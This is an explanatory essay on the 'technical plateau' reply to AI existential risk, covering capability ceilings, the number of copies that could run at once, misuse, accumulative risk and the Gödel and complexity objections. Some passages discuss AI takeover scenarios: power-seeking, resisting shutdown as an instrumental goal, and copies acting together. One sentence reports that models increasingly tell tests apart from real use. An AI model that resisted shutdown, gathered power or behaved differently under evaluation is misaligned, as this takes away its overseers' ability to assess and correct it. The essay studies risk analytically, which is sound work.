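# Could AI stop improving before it can threaten humanity? The technical plateau argument

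## What is a technical plateau?

A technical plateau is one way humanity might survive advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In this scenario, the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds a system powerful enough to destroy humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), uses the term for one reply to an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Together the premises imply that AI will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them.

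Cappelen and colleagues call each way of rejecting a premise a "survival story", and they describe four.

| Survival story | What happens | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | "Scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful" | AI will become extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | "Humanity bans research into AI systems becoming extremely powerful" | AI will become extremely powerful |
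| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |
| Oversight | Extremely powerful AI exists, and people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity | Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity |

Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, an image that safety researchers use for accidents. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only where the holes in all the slices line up, so one sound slice is enough to prevent it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds that these slices come in a set order. In a pandemic, border closures and hand-washing work at the same time and independently, but Cappelen and colleagues define each slice to come into play only when the earlier ones have failed. Technical plateau comes first. If it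 holds, humanity never needs a ban, AI with harmless goals, or a dependable off switch.

A technical plateau would therefore require very little action from anyone. Cappelen and colleagues write that under a strong technical plateau, extremely powerful systems will never emerge, "because there is no way to build them", and safety researchers should turn to less dramatic harms such as malfunctions and misinformation. But a government that wrongly counted on a plateau would face extremely powerful AI with no other defences ready.

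Earlier writers on AI risk mostly listed what would have to be true for AI to destroy humanity and asked how likely each item was. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung (2025), who has used this method himself, credits the survival stories with showing that neither side can treat its view as the default. The claim that AI will stop improving is a forecast about the whole future of a science, and it needs evidence just as much as the opposite forecast does. Dung also doubts that the four stories cover every way of surviving. For instance, many rival superhuman AIs might hold one another in check, and Cappelen and colleagues, in their replies to critics, say they are happy to include that as a fifth story.

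### What "extremely powerful" means

Cappelen and colleagues call an AI system extremely powerful if it has the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. They do not define the term by intelligence, consciousness or comparison with human experts, and they think that AI of roughly human intelligence might qualify if there were enough of it in the right positions.

"Survival" also has a technical sense in this taxonomy, which counts three outcomes as a failure to survive. These are extinction, near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years, and loss of autonomy, in which AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their future. The taxonomy excludes "mere loss of control", in which AI holds political power over humanity but may still allow people a good deal of freedom in their personal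 lives. It counts this outcome as survival, though many readers would regard permanent government by machines as a disaster.

Under this definition, AI that killed millions of people but left humanity able to recover would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. The paper invites readers who care more about catastrophes to substitute that notion throughout. This changes what a technical plateau requires, because ruling out lesser harms takes a barrier at a lower level of AI capability.

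Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, states a causal link that the original paper only implies. On Svarc's reading, AI destroys humanity if people develop extremely powerful AI and this development is in some non-trivial way causally responsible for extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. Human deaths from an unrelated plague would not count, even if powerful AI existed at the time.

Cappelen and colleagues highlight two ways AI could destroy humanity: a terrorist group could misuse a system, or a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with human interests) could go rogue. They interpret "technical plateau" strongly, as a barrier that rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity in either way. Some popular reassurances therefore don't establish a plateau. For example, if machines never form goals of their own, no system will go rogue, but a tool without goals might still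 help a small group make a weapon that the group could never have designed unaided.

In a marginal case of misuse, a modest AI system might add only a little to the abilities of an already very powerful terrorist organisation, but enough to make it a threat to everyone. If the organisation then destroyed humanity, the authors allow that one could blame something other than AI, such as the terrorists. They think the choice matters little for their estimates, because those can accommodate other dangers too.

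Vredenburgh (2025) presents a harder case in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which arrive in one abrupt event such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up as a system loses its resilience. Her model for accumulative risk is a financial crisis, in which many connected banks grow fragile together until a shock sets off the collapse. Vredenburgh argues that if AI spreads through politics, business and armed forces in the same way, a technical limit on AI's capabilities does not remove the danger.

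Cappelen and colleagues reply that if relatively weak AI caused human extinction over hundreds of years, that would not be a technical plateau by their definition, because the AI was evidently powerful enough to cause extinction. This is consistent, but it means that whether a given level of capability is safe depends partly on how widely people use the systems and what they connect them to, so no laboratory test of a model could settle the question. It also means that the safe level is lower than talk of AI "hitting a wall" would suggest. Vredenburgh's other objection is that a future of permanently miserable human lives ought to count as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues largely concede this, since their definition does not include such a future.

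Cappelen and colleagues set their horizon at a few thousand years, though they say their challenges also apply to shorter periods. By comparison, electronic computers have existed for about eighty years.

### The border with cultural plateau

In one plateau story, researchers try to build extremely powerful AI and fail, while in the other, humanity forbids them to try. Both could be true at once, if humanity banned research that would have failed anyway. The paper explains how to treat this overlap by imagining two companies that each send a boat to a person stranded on an island, who boards the first. To work out the person's chances of rescue, it helps to ask whether the second company would have sent a boat even if the first had not. Similarly, the paper asks how likely a ban would be if the science allowed extremely powerful AI.

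Cappelen and colleagues regard scientific progress as partly cultural, because it depends on investment, talent and the right norms among researchers as well as on facts about algorithms. If AI research struggled because funders lost interest, or because customs in the field steered people away from ideas that would have worked, they say this could count as either a technical or a cultural plateau, and they leave the choice to the reader.

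The classification matters for safety over thousands of years because a lack of funding doesn't change what is possible, and a later generation with more money can resume the work. A shortage of money is close to a scientific barrier only if no society could ever afford the next step. Customs among researchers are similar to funding limits, since they tend to change when new researchers replace the old ones.

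### How companies build a current model

Most arguments for a technical plateau point to some ingredient of today's AI that might run out or stop working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains deep learning, the method behind today's AI. A model is a network of simple processing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called a weight. The model learns from examples rather than from rules written by people. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better.

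The first stage of training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, cut it into short pieces, and have the model predict each piece from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. They then score the model with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss on a piece is about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of one in ten, about 0.7 at one in two, and zero at complete certainty.

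Average loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because text is not fully predictable. Almost any model can finish "The capital of France is", but no model can reliably supply the name that follows "My sister is called". Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text. Most people want to know what a model can do, such as whether it can run a laboratory or plan a war, and nobody can tell that directly from its loss.

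Post-training follows pretraining, and a large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and developers adjust it according to how well it did. In the version that uses human feedback, as Cappelen and colleagues describe it, people see two answers to the same request and give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training moves the model towards the answers people liked. In another version, the task has a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests, and the model is rewarded for success without a person judging each attempt.

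All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, specialised labour and computing resources.

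The sources of improvement have also changed. Earlier gains came largely from training bigger models on more data with more compute. The same experts find that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the moment of use, when a "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before answering. This complicates any prediction of a plateau, because developers who run short of one input may be able to rely more on another. Anyone who forecasts a limit from a single shortage still has to show that other inputs can't make up for it.

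### What a plateau would require

Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to the technical plateau argument. First, once AI reaches roughly human level, people could use it to improve AI, and each gain would speed up the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might carry AI far past human intelligence. Second, AI may not need superior intelligence to be dangerous, since millions of human-level systems could come to run large parts of the economy and the world's weapons. Third, they see good evidence that researchers are well on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. "Scaling laws", which are fitted formulas that relate a model's accuracy to the compute used to train it, have predicted many of the results so far, and models trained with more compute tend to develop new abilities. Cappelen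 and colleagues also consider two defences of the argument. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hold that making language models larger will never give them the ability to plan, so AGI would need a fundamentally new design. Others worry that human-written text will run out and that models will fail to learn from machine-written text. Cappelen and colleagues reply that both points may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia.

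That answer is hard to rebut because both defences are about present methods. A critic who says that AGI needs a new design allows that a new design might deliver it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" That may be right, but it is also a claim about present methods, and it seems unlikely that researchers would keep to those for a few thousand years.

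Given these definitions and this exchange, a defender of technical plateau first has to establish that the barrier is real, meaning that something about the world, or about what people and their tools can discover, stops the research. Disappointing products and falling share prices can be signs of such a barrier, but they also have other causes.

On the strong reading, the barrier must also lie below the level at which AI could destroy humanity, whether through its own actions or through its use by people who want that outcome. Physics surely sets some limit on what any computer can do, but that limit would not protect humanity if machines well below it could already end human life.

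The barrier also has to last. Over a few thousand years, people could develop new kinds of hardware and theories that nobody has yet thought of, and many rich and determined states could try to break through. The barrier has to hold against all of this, since a single success anywhere would end the plateau.

A single barrier has to meet all three conditions. If a shortage held AI at a safe level for twenty years, and a law of physics capped it at a dangerous level, AI would rise to the dangerous level once the shortage ended and stay there.

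### Ceiling, stall and slowdown

A technical plateau requires a ceiling, which is a level of capability that no amount of time, money or ingenuity can get past. In everyday talk, AI "plateauing" can also mean a stall, where progress halts for a while and may restart, or a slowdown, where capability keeps rising but more slowly.

Another expert who responded to the survey drew a comparison with Moore's law, the long-running trend of engineers fitting ever more transistors on a chip. If that trend continued without limit, the respondent pointed out, transistors would end up smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than any atom. The respondent suggested that the underlying model may have a plateau that could "inhibit or completely stop progress". The respondent is right that such trends must end, since no physical quantity shrinks or grows exponentially for ever. But the answer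 groups inhibiting progress with stopping it completely, and only a complete and lasting stop would be a technical plateau. We also can't infer that a trend will end at a safe level just because it must end somewhere.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats a stall and a slowdown as separate cases. Its four scenarios are "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows" and two in which progress continues or accelerates. According to The Northlines' summary of the paper, even in the stall companies keep spreading existing abilities and building applications on them. The British government's GO-Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), likewise expects that gains could continue through a significant slowdown, as people find new ways to build AI into products. It adds that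 AI could do significant harm without any dramatic improvement in capability, for example through cyberattacks. Neither report considers the far future, so even their most pessimistic scenarios for AI progress describe a stall or a slowdown and leave open whether there is a ceiling.

In the early years of a plateau, a permanent ceiling and a temporary stall would both appear as a flat line on a graph. To call it a ceiling, one would need to explain why progress had stopped and give a reason to think the cause was permanent.

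A slowdown is easier to recognise, but it provides little safety over a long period. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the best models complete about half the time. This rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. GO-Science cautions that success on these tasks does not imply the same independence in the world at large. But if the pace fell to one doubling a year, a severe slowdown, the 12 hours would still grow to more than 12,000 after ten years, or about six years of one person's full-time work.

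## How low would the ceiling have to be to keep humanity safe?

Let C be the ceiling on AI capability, and let D be the danger level, the lowest capability at which AI could destroy humanity. A technical plateau would protect humanity only if C were lower than D. Public arguments about whether AI is "hitting a wall" are nearly always about C alone.

D is hard to locate, and it changes over time. It falls as people connect AI to more of what they depend on, and rises with good vaccines and well-defended computer networks. To keep humanity safe over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, C would have to stay below the lowest value D reaches in that time.

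There are several reasons to think that D is lower than many people imagine. They picture the danger as a single machine far more intelligent than any human. If only such a machine could destroy humanity, D would be very high, and a ceiling anywhere near human level would be low enough.

### Power without superintelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) ask how AI systems that sought power might get it. One way is through "supercapability", meaning exceptional skill at tasks that help in gaining power, such as developing military technology, spreading misinformation or making money on the stock market. They prefer this word to "superintelligence" because the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity or the machines to be conscious. A ceiling near human level would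 rule out supercapability.

A technical plateau would not rule out what Cappelen and colleagues call supernumerosity. Copying software is cheap and easy, so the population of capable AI systems could grow quickly, and if the systems cooperated, their numbers alone might let them seize a good deal of power. The danger Cappelen and colleagues describe also includes power that people might hand over voluntarily because the systems are useful, for instance if armed forces let AI control their drones.

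This argument assumes that the systems have goals, and that they would gather resources and resist being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues report doubts about both assumptions. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that only some of the proposed sub-goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, and the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that a conclusion is plausible, not to prove it. Supernumerosity therefore doesn't establish that human-level AI would destroy humanity. But the technical plateau argument works only if scientific barriers make it impossible for AI to destroy humanity, and a ceiling at human level would leave that possible.

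### How many copies could run at once?

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives an estimate for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimate starts from OpenAI's hardware. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and compares a day's output with the amount of thinking one person does in a working day.

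| Step | Epoch AI's estimate for October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips that OpenAI uses to run its models | About 480,000, counted in units of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Calculation from those chips in a day | About 10 trillion trillion floating-point operations |
| Calculation that GPT-5 needs for each token | 100 billion to 600 billion operations |
| Tokens that the chips could produce in a day | Roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion |
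| Tokens in a day, after combining this range with data on ChatGPT's use | About 19 trillion |

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be less useful than a token's worth of human thought.

The other conversion therefore uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods and gets a median of about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

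The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough guide. An older method, which divides the computing power of the same chips by a guess at a human brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers.

OpenAI's hardware has also grown since then. The 7 million figure was based on OpenAI having about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for training, research and running models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's total at 1.7 million for 2025. If the same share of chips ran models and nothing else changed, 7 million would become about 11 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6 times in a year. If OpenAI kept pace with that growth, the same method would give around 50 million workers by late 2026, though a newer model that needed more computation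 per token would lower the number.

Separately, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates from the supply of fast memory for AI chips how many agents could run at once across the whole industry, not just one company. The memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents using leading models, or billions using efficient open models, according to the report. An agent running all day works the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts, so at human pace the leading-model agents would do the work of roughly 100 million to 500 million people.

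People who expect human-level AI have reached numbers of this size by other reasoning. Training a model costs far more than running it, so anyone who can afford to train one can also afford to run many copies. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post that Bales and colleagues cite, Holden Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies at the low end of that range would match ten million people.

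We can't tell from these calculations what a real human-level system would cost to run. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, and says that GPT-5 could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. A system that could do those jobs might need much more computation per job. But running costs have been falling fast. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% per quarter. A ceiling on AI's capabilities would not by itself stop that fall, so the number of copies could keep rising long after capabilities stopped improving.

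Seven million copies would not be much of a threat through numbers alone, however, because the world's human workforce runs into billions. Copies of one model share the same training and might share the same flaw or unwanted goal, which would make it easier for them to act together than for a random crowd of people. But they run on chips that people own and can switch off. The danger depends much more on the positions people give them than on their number. A human-level ceiling would be fairly safe if people kept AI from controlling weapons and essential services, and much less safe if they didn't. Humanity would therefore still depend on good oversight, which a technical plateau was supposed to make unnecessary.

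### Misuse

The strong reading of technical plateau also covers terrorists who use AI as a tool. The AI only has to supply whatever skill the group lacks, so it need not reach human level at everything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations, but AI also helps defenders, and the report considers it uncertain which side will gain more.

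Leading AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of relevant biological knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers test whether such knowledge makes a practical difference through "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet, usually on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one, using systems without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm this, and they report that some experts still see serious obstacles for novices, who would have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

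Several developers have defined thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and in 2025 three of them acted on those thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", a category for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", as a precaution because it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. The successors of these models are more capable, so it is probably now harder to rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

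These thresholds concern severe harm, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of D. A weapon could kill a very large number of people without coming close to ending humanity, which would require reaching nearly everyone and preventing the survivors from recovering. The evaluations still matter a great deal to readers who care about catastrophes as well as extinction, and Cappelen and colleagues allow catastrophe to be substituted for extinction. For these readers, a safe ceiling might have had to stop AI at about the level of the 2025 models, which AI has already passed.

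Developers' safeguards don't help the plateau argument much either. Safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests leave the underlying capability in place, and users can remove them from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. During a plateau lasting thousands of years, the best possible model would presumably become cheap and common, because everyone would have time to catch up. A safe ceiling would therefore have to be low enough for humanity to survive even if everyone, including its worst enemies, had that model.

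Testing may also fail to show how capable a model is. Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A government checking whether AI had stopped at a safe level would have to allow for this error as well as its uncertainty about D.

### Slow damage from weaker AI

Vredenburgh objects that AI could weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse, which would put D lower still. This objection builds on the idea of accumulative risk, which Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out at length in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

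Kasirzadeh illustrates this kind of risk with an imagined world in 2035. Convincing fake videos and personalised propaganda make it almost impossible to tell what is true. Criminals break into internet-connected household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and people stop trusting the media and public institutions. AI also helps create financial products that few people understand, which makes markets less stable. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. A healthy society might have coped with the blackouts, but the earlier damage has left this one much less able to respond.

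Some parts of this scenario involve fairly strong AI. Small laboratories with little expertise use it to develop deadlier pathogens, and networks of hijacked devices start to act as agents and attack national infrastructure. A sufficiently low ceiling would prevent both, so the scenario is weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that AI could destroy humanity even if its capabilities stayed low.

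Vredenburgh's own example, from banking, shows the mechanism more clearly. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so one bank's difficulties did not spread or prompt stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves fell past a tipping point. If societies came to depend on AI in the same way, there might be no early accident to frighten people into acting. She suggests that governments could monitor the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a sudden shock. Such monitoring would be necessary even if AI had stopped improving.

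The analogy illustrates hidden fragility well, but it doesn't extend to human extinction. Financial crises cause great hardship, but economies have generally recovered from them. Accumulative damage would count as a failure to survive only if it killed nearly everyone or left people permanently unable to control their future. The latter seems easier to imagine, since people who relied on AI for generations might lose the skills and institutions they needed to do without it. But "permanently" is a strong claim about societies that would have thousands of years to rebuild.

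Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that any AI that caused extinction, even slowly, would have been too powerful to fit the technical plateau scenario. They add that AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

Their reply makes the plateau safe by definition, because any example of AI destroying humanity during a technical plateau would show that C had been above D after all. But it also makes the story harder to believe. Its defender now has to argue that science will stop below any level at which AI could ruin a society over thousands of years, even a society that uses the technology recklessly. Today's systems might already be above that level. If they are, then technical plateau has already failed, even if AI research ends tomorrow and never resumes.

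The reply also makes the second premise, that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, harder to believe. The premise is more plausible for a superintelligent system with hostile goals than for a mediocre one that does harm only if people keep using it badly for centuries, since people might notice the damage and repair their institutions in time. But this way of surviving fits poorly into the four stories. The oversight story is about detecting and disabling systems that aim to destroy humanity, and the AI in Vredenburgh's case may have no such aim. The alignment story is about AI whose goals hold it back, but here the harm comes from how people use the systems and how much they depend on them. Cappelen and colleagues could add a story about resilient institutions, just as they accepted one about rival AIs that restrain each other. Without it, their reply excludes some futures from technical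 plateau that have no obvious place in the other stories.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to put D much higher. They argue that people worried about AI confuse capability with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and institutions, and they can use AI to become more powerful still. A capable AI system gains power of its own only if people let it, so people can protect themselves by limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it.

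Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater capability would help as much as people fear. Human chess players fall far short of perfect play, so machines have had room to overtake them. Forecasting an election is different because much of the outcome depends on chance events that no amount of intelligence could foresee. They think trained people are already close to the limit both at forecasting elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either task, particularly when the humans work in teams.

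A natural limit on forecasting and persuasion would lie in the world rather than in the machines. Computers could improve forever and still be unable to predict a coin toss. Planning a takeover plausibly depends heavily on both skills. If it does, a low limit on them would make every AI less dangerous, however intelligent it was.

Contests between AI and teams of trained forecasters could test the prediction, but only over several years. A single tie would not be enough, because AI would draw level with the best people whether it was nearing a natural limit or about to overtake them. A long run of ties would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while a clear and growing lead for AI would count heavily against it.

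Bengio and colleagues find that in experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans. However, changing what someone believes is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion, their argument would greatly weaken the fear of a single AI mastermind that foresees everything and can persuade anyone of anything. It would do less to address supernumerosity. An AI that forecasts as well as a professional team becomes more useful to its owner when it can work on thousands of questions at once, and a merely competent persuader could hold a separate conversation with every voter in a country. A limit on forecasting also doesn't carry over to every other skill that matters. Searching for flaws in software is more like chess than like predicting an election, because the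 flaws are already in the code and a better searcher will find more of them.

The distinction between capability and power also depends on people continuing to withhold power from AI. Bales and colleagues expect competition between companies and between governments to push them to give it more, since whoever hands more work to AI may gain an advantage. If that pressure outweighs caution, people will give AI more responsibility and D will fall, even if AI never improves.

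## Is there a fundamental barrier to machine intelligence?

A technical plateau would be most secure if it rested on a fundamental limit, meaning a fact of mathematics or physics that no amount of money, time or ingenuity could change. Engineers might one day overcome a practical limit, such as a shortage of chips. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have proposed several fundamental limits. Even a mathematically sound limit would keep humanity safe only if it held C, the ceiling on AI capability, below D, the level at which AI could destroy humanity.

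### Is "more intelligent than humans" well defined?

Forecasts of superintelligence seem to need a scale on which to place people and machines. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) analyses the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far above that human as that human is above a mouse.

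These definitions are empty if there is no overall amount of intelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe the worry that learning, reasoning, language use and creativity may not combine into one property with a magnitude. If a new model is better than the last at mathematics but worse at judging people, neither is more intelligent without some way to weigh one ability against the other. An endless series of ever more intelligent machines might then be impossible because the description makes no sense.

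People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many researchers explain this by a general factor called g, which is psychologists' candidate for a single quantity of intelligence. But Chalmers notes that a correlation among humans need not hold among machines.

One reply avoids the problem by appealing to speed, which certainly has a magnitude. As Cappelen and colleagues report, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. In one second, this being would do about 32,000 years of human thinking. Even at a thousand times human speed, it would do the thinking of a forty-year career in about two weeks.

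Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he would not count the fast mind as more intelligent. The distinction hardly matters for safety, because an opponent with a year to consider each move has an enormous advantage either way. But a fast thinker still has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a factory to deliver parts, and human-style thought might be unable to solve some problems, however long it went on.

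Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that replaces intelligence with two specific capacities. The first, G, is one that helps in building AI, such as programming. The second, H, is one that people care about for its own sake, such as the ability to do science or create weapons.

Let G(x) be system x's score on the first capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest such score of any system that x could create. Suppose that humans can create a system that scores δ times as high as they do, where δ is greater than 1, and that along the chain of systems that follows, any rise in G brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. The first machine can then create a second that scores at least δ² times as high as humans, and the nth machine can score at least δⁿ times as high. If each generation scored 10% higher than the last, the forty-ninth would score more than 100 times as high as humans. H,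 the score on the second capacity, also rises, provided that a large enough increase in G can always produce some given increase in H.

Wars, bans or lack of interest could interrupt the chain, and Chalmers allows for all of these. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that gains stay proportionate, but his objection is about how far AI will improve. The claim that AI could improve a great deal makes sense even if intelligence isn't a single thing.

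The danger doesn't depend on intelligence having a single scale either. Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful AI by what it could do to humanity, which depends on whether it has the necessary skills. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) consider the view that intelligence is a messy collection of rules of thumb, each suited to its own task. They answer that a machine that had mastered all the rules humans use would still be dangerous.

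The objection still raises a useful question about how closely different abilities go together, which Chalmers regards as open for machines. If machines can have some abilities without others, C is a list of separate ceilings, and a low ceiling on one indispensable skill might be enough for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting and persuasion has this form. Such an argument needs evidence about the particular skill, and the observation that intelligence is many things doesn't provide any.

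### Gödel's theorem

A second argument starts from a result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The result concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic.

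He did this by constructing, for any such system F, a statement S about whole numbers that is true exactly when F has no proof of S. Suppose F did prove S. Then F, which is strong enough to check proofs, could also prove that a proof of S exists. That amounts to proving that S is false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of S, and S is true.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that no machine is the equal of a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Suppose that a machine could do everything a mathematician does to establish truths of arithmetic. The statements it could ever produce would be the theorems of some formal system F, and F cannot prove its own S. The mathematician, however, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that S is true, so she can do something that the machine can't. The same reasoning applies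 to any machine.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made before Lucas's paper appeared, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then S is true. The machine can prove that too. To assert S itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that F cannot prove its own consistency, and it is far from clear that she can establish it either. If F describes her own mind, it is an extremely complex system that nobody has written down or checked for consistency.

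People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a small set of axioms that seemed obvious to him. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that the theorem should be applied to mathematicians' considered judgement, after they have corrected their mistakes. But then the argument assumes that this idealised judgement is free of error and that we can know it is. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine has no reason to grant this.

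Chalmers gives a different reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical. In that case, people might build artificial systems that use the same processes, and Penrose's argument would not rule those systems out.

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against the popular idea that Gödel's theorem limits machines to routine calculation and leaves deep mathematics to people. It doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, who never claimed that a machine could not find some particular proof. Mathematicians can in principle write any ordinary proof in a formal system, and a program that listed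 every possible proof in that system would eventually reach it. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that a given system cannot prove.

Those statements have very little to do with danger. If Lucas were right, a person could recognise certain truths that a given machine could not, but the machine could still find flaws in software or design a pathogen. Gödel's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that C is below D, whatever it implies about minds.

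### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that engineers will never even match the general abilities of a crow. Landgrebe runs an AI company and Smith is a philosopher. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Their argument is that nobody can use those laws to predict what it will do:

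1. AGI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Simon (2023), reviewing the book for the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, lists the seven features by which Landgrebe and Smith identify complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time. Its parts interact in different ways depending on their kind, and several physical forces act on them at once. A flow of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, as food does for an animal. Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing. Nobody can predict its path by averaging over its possible states. It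 is also chaotic, so a tiny initial difference can lead to a very large one later. The weather and the stock market are familiar examples.

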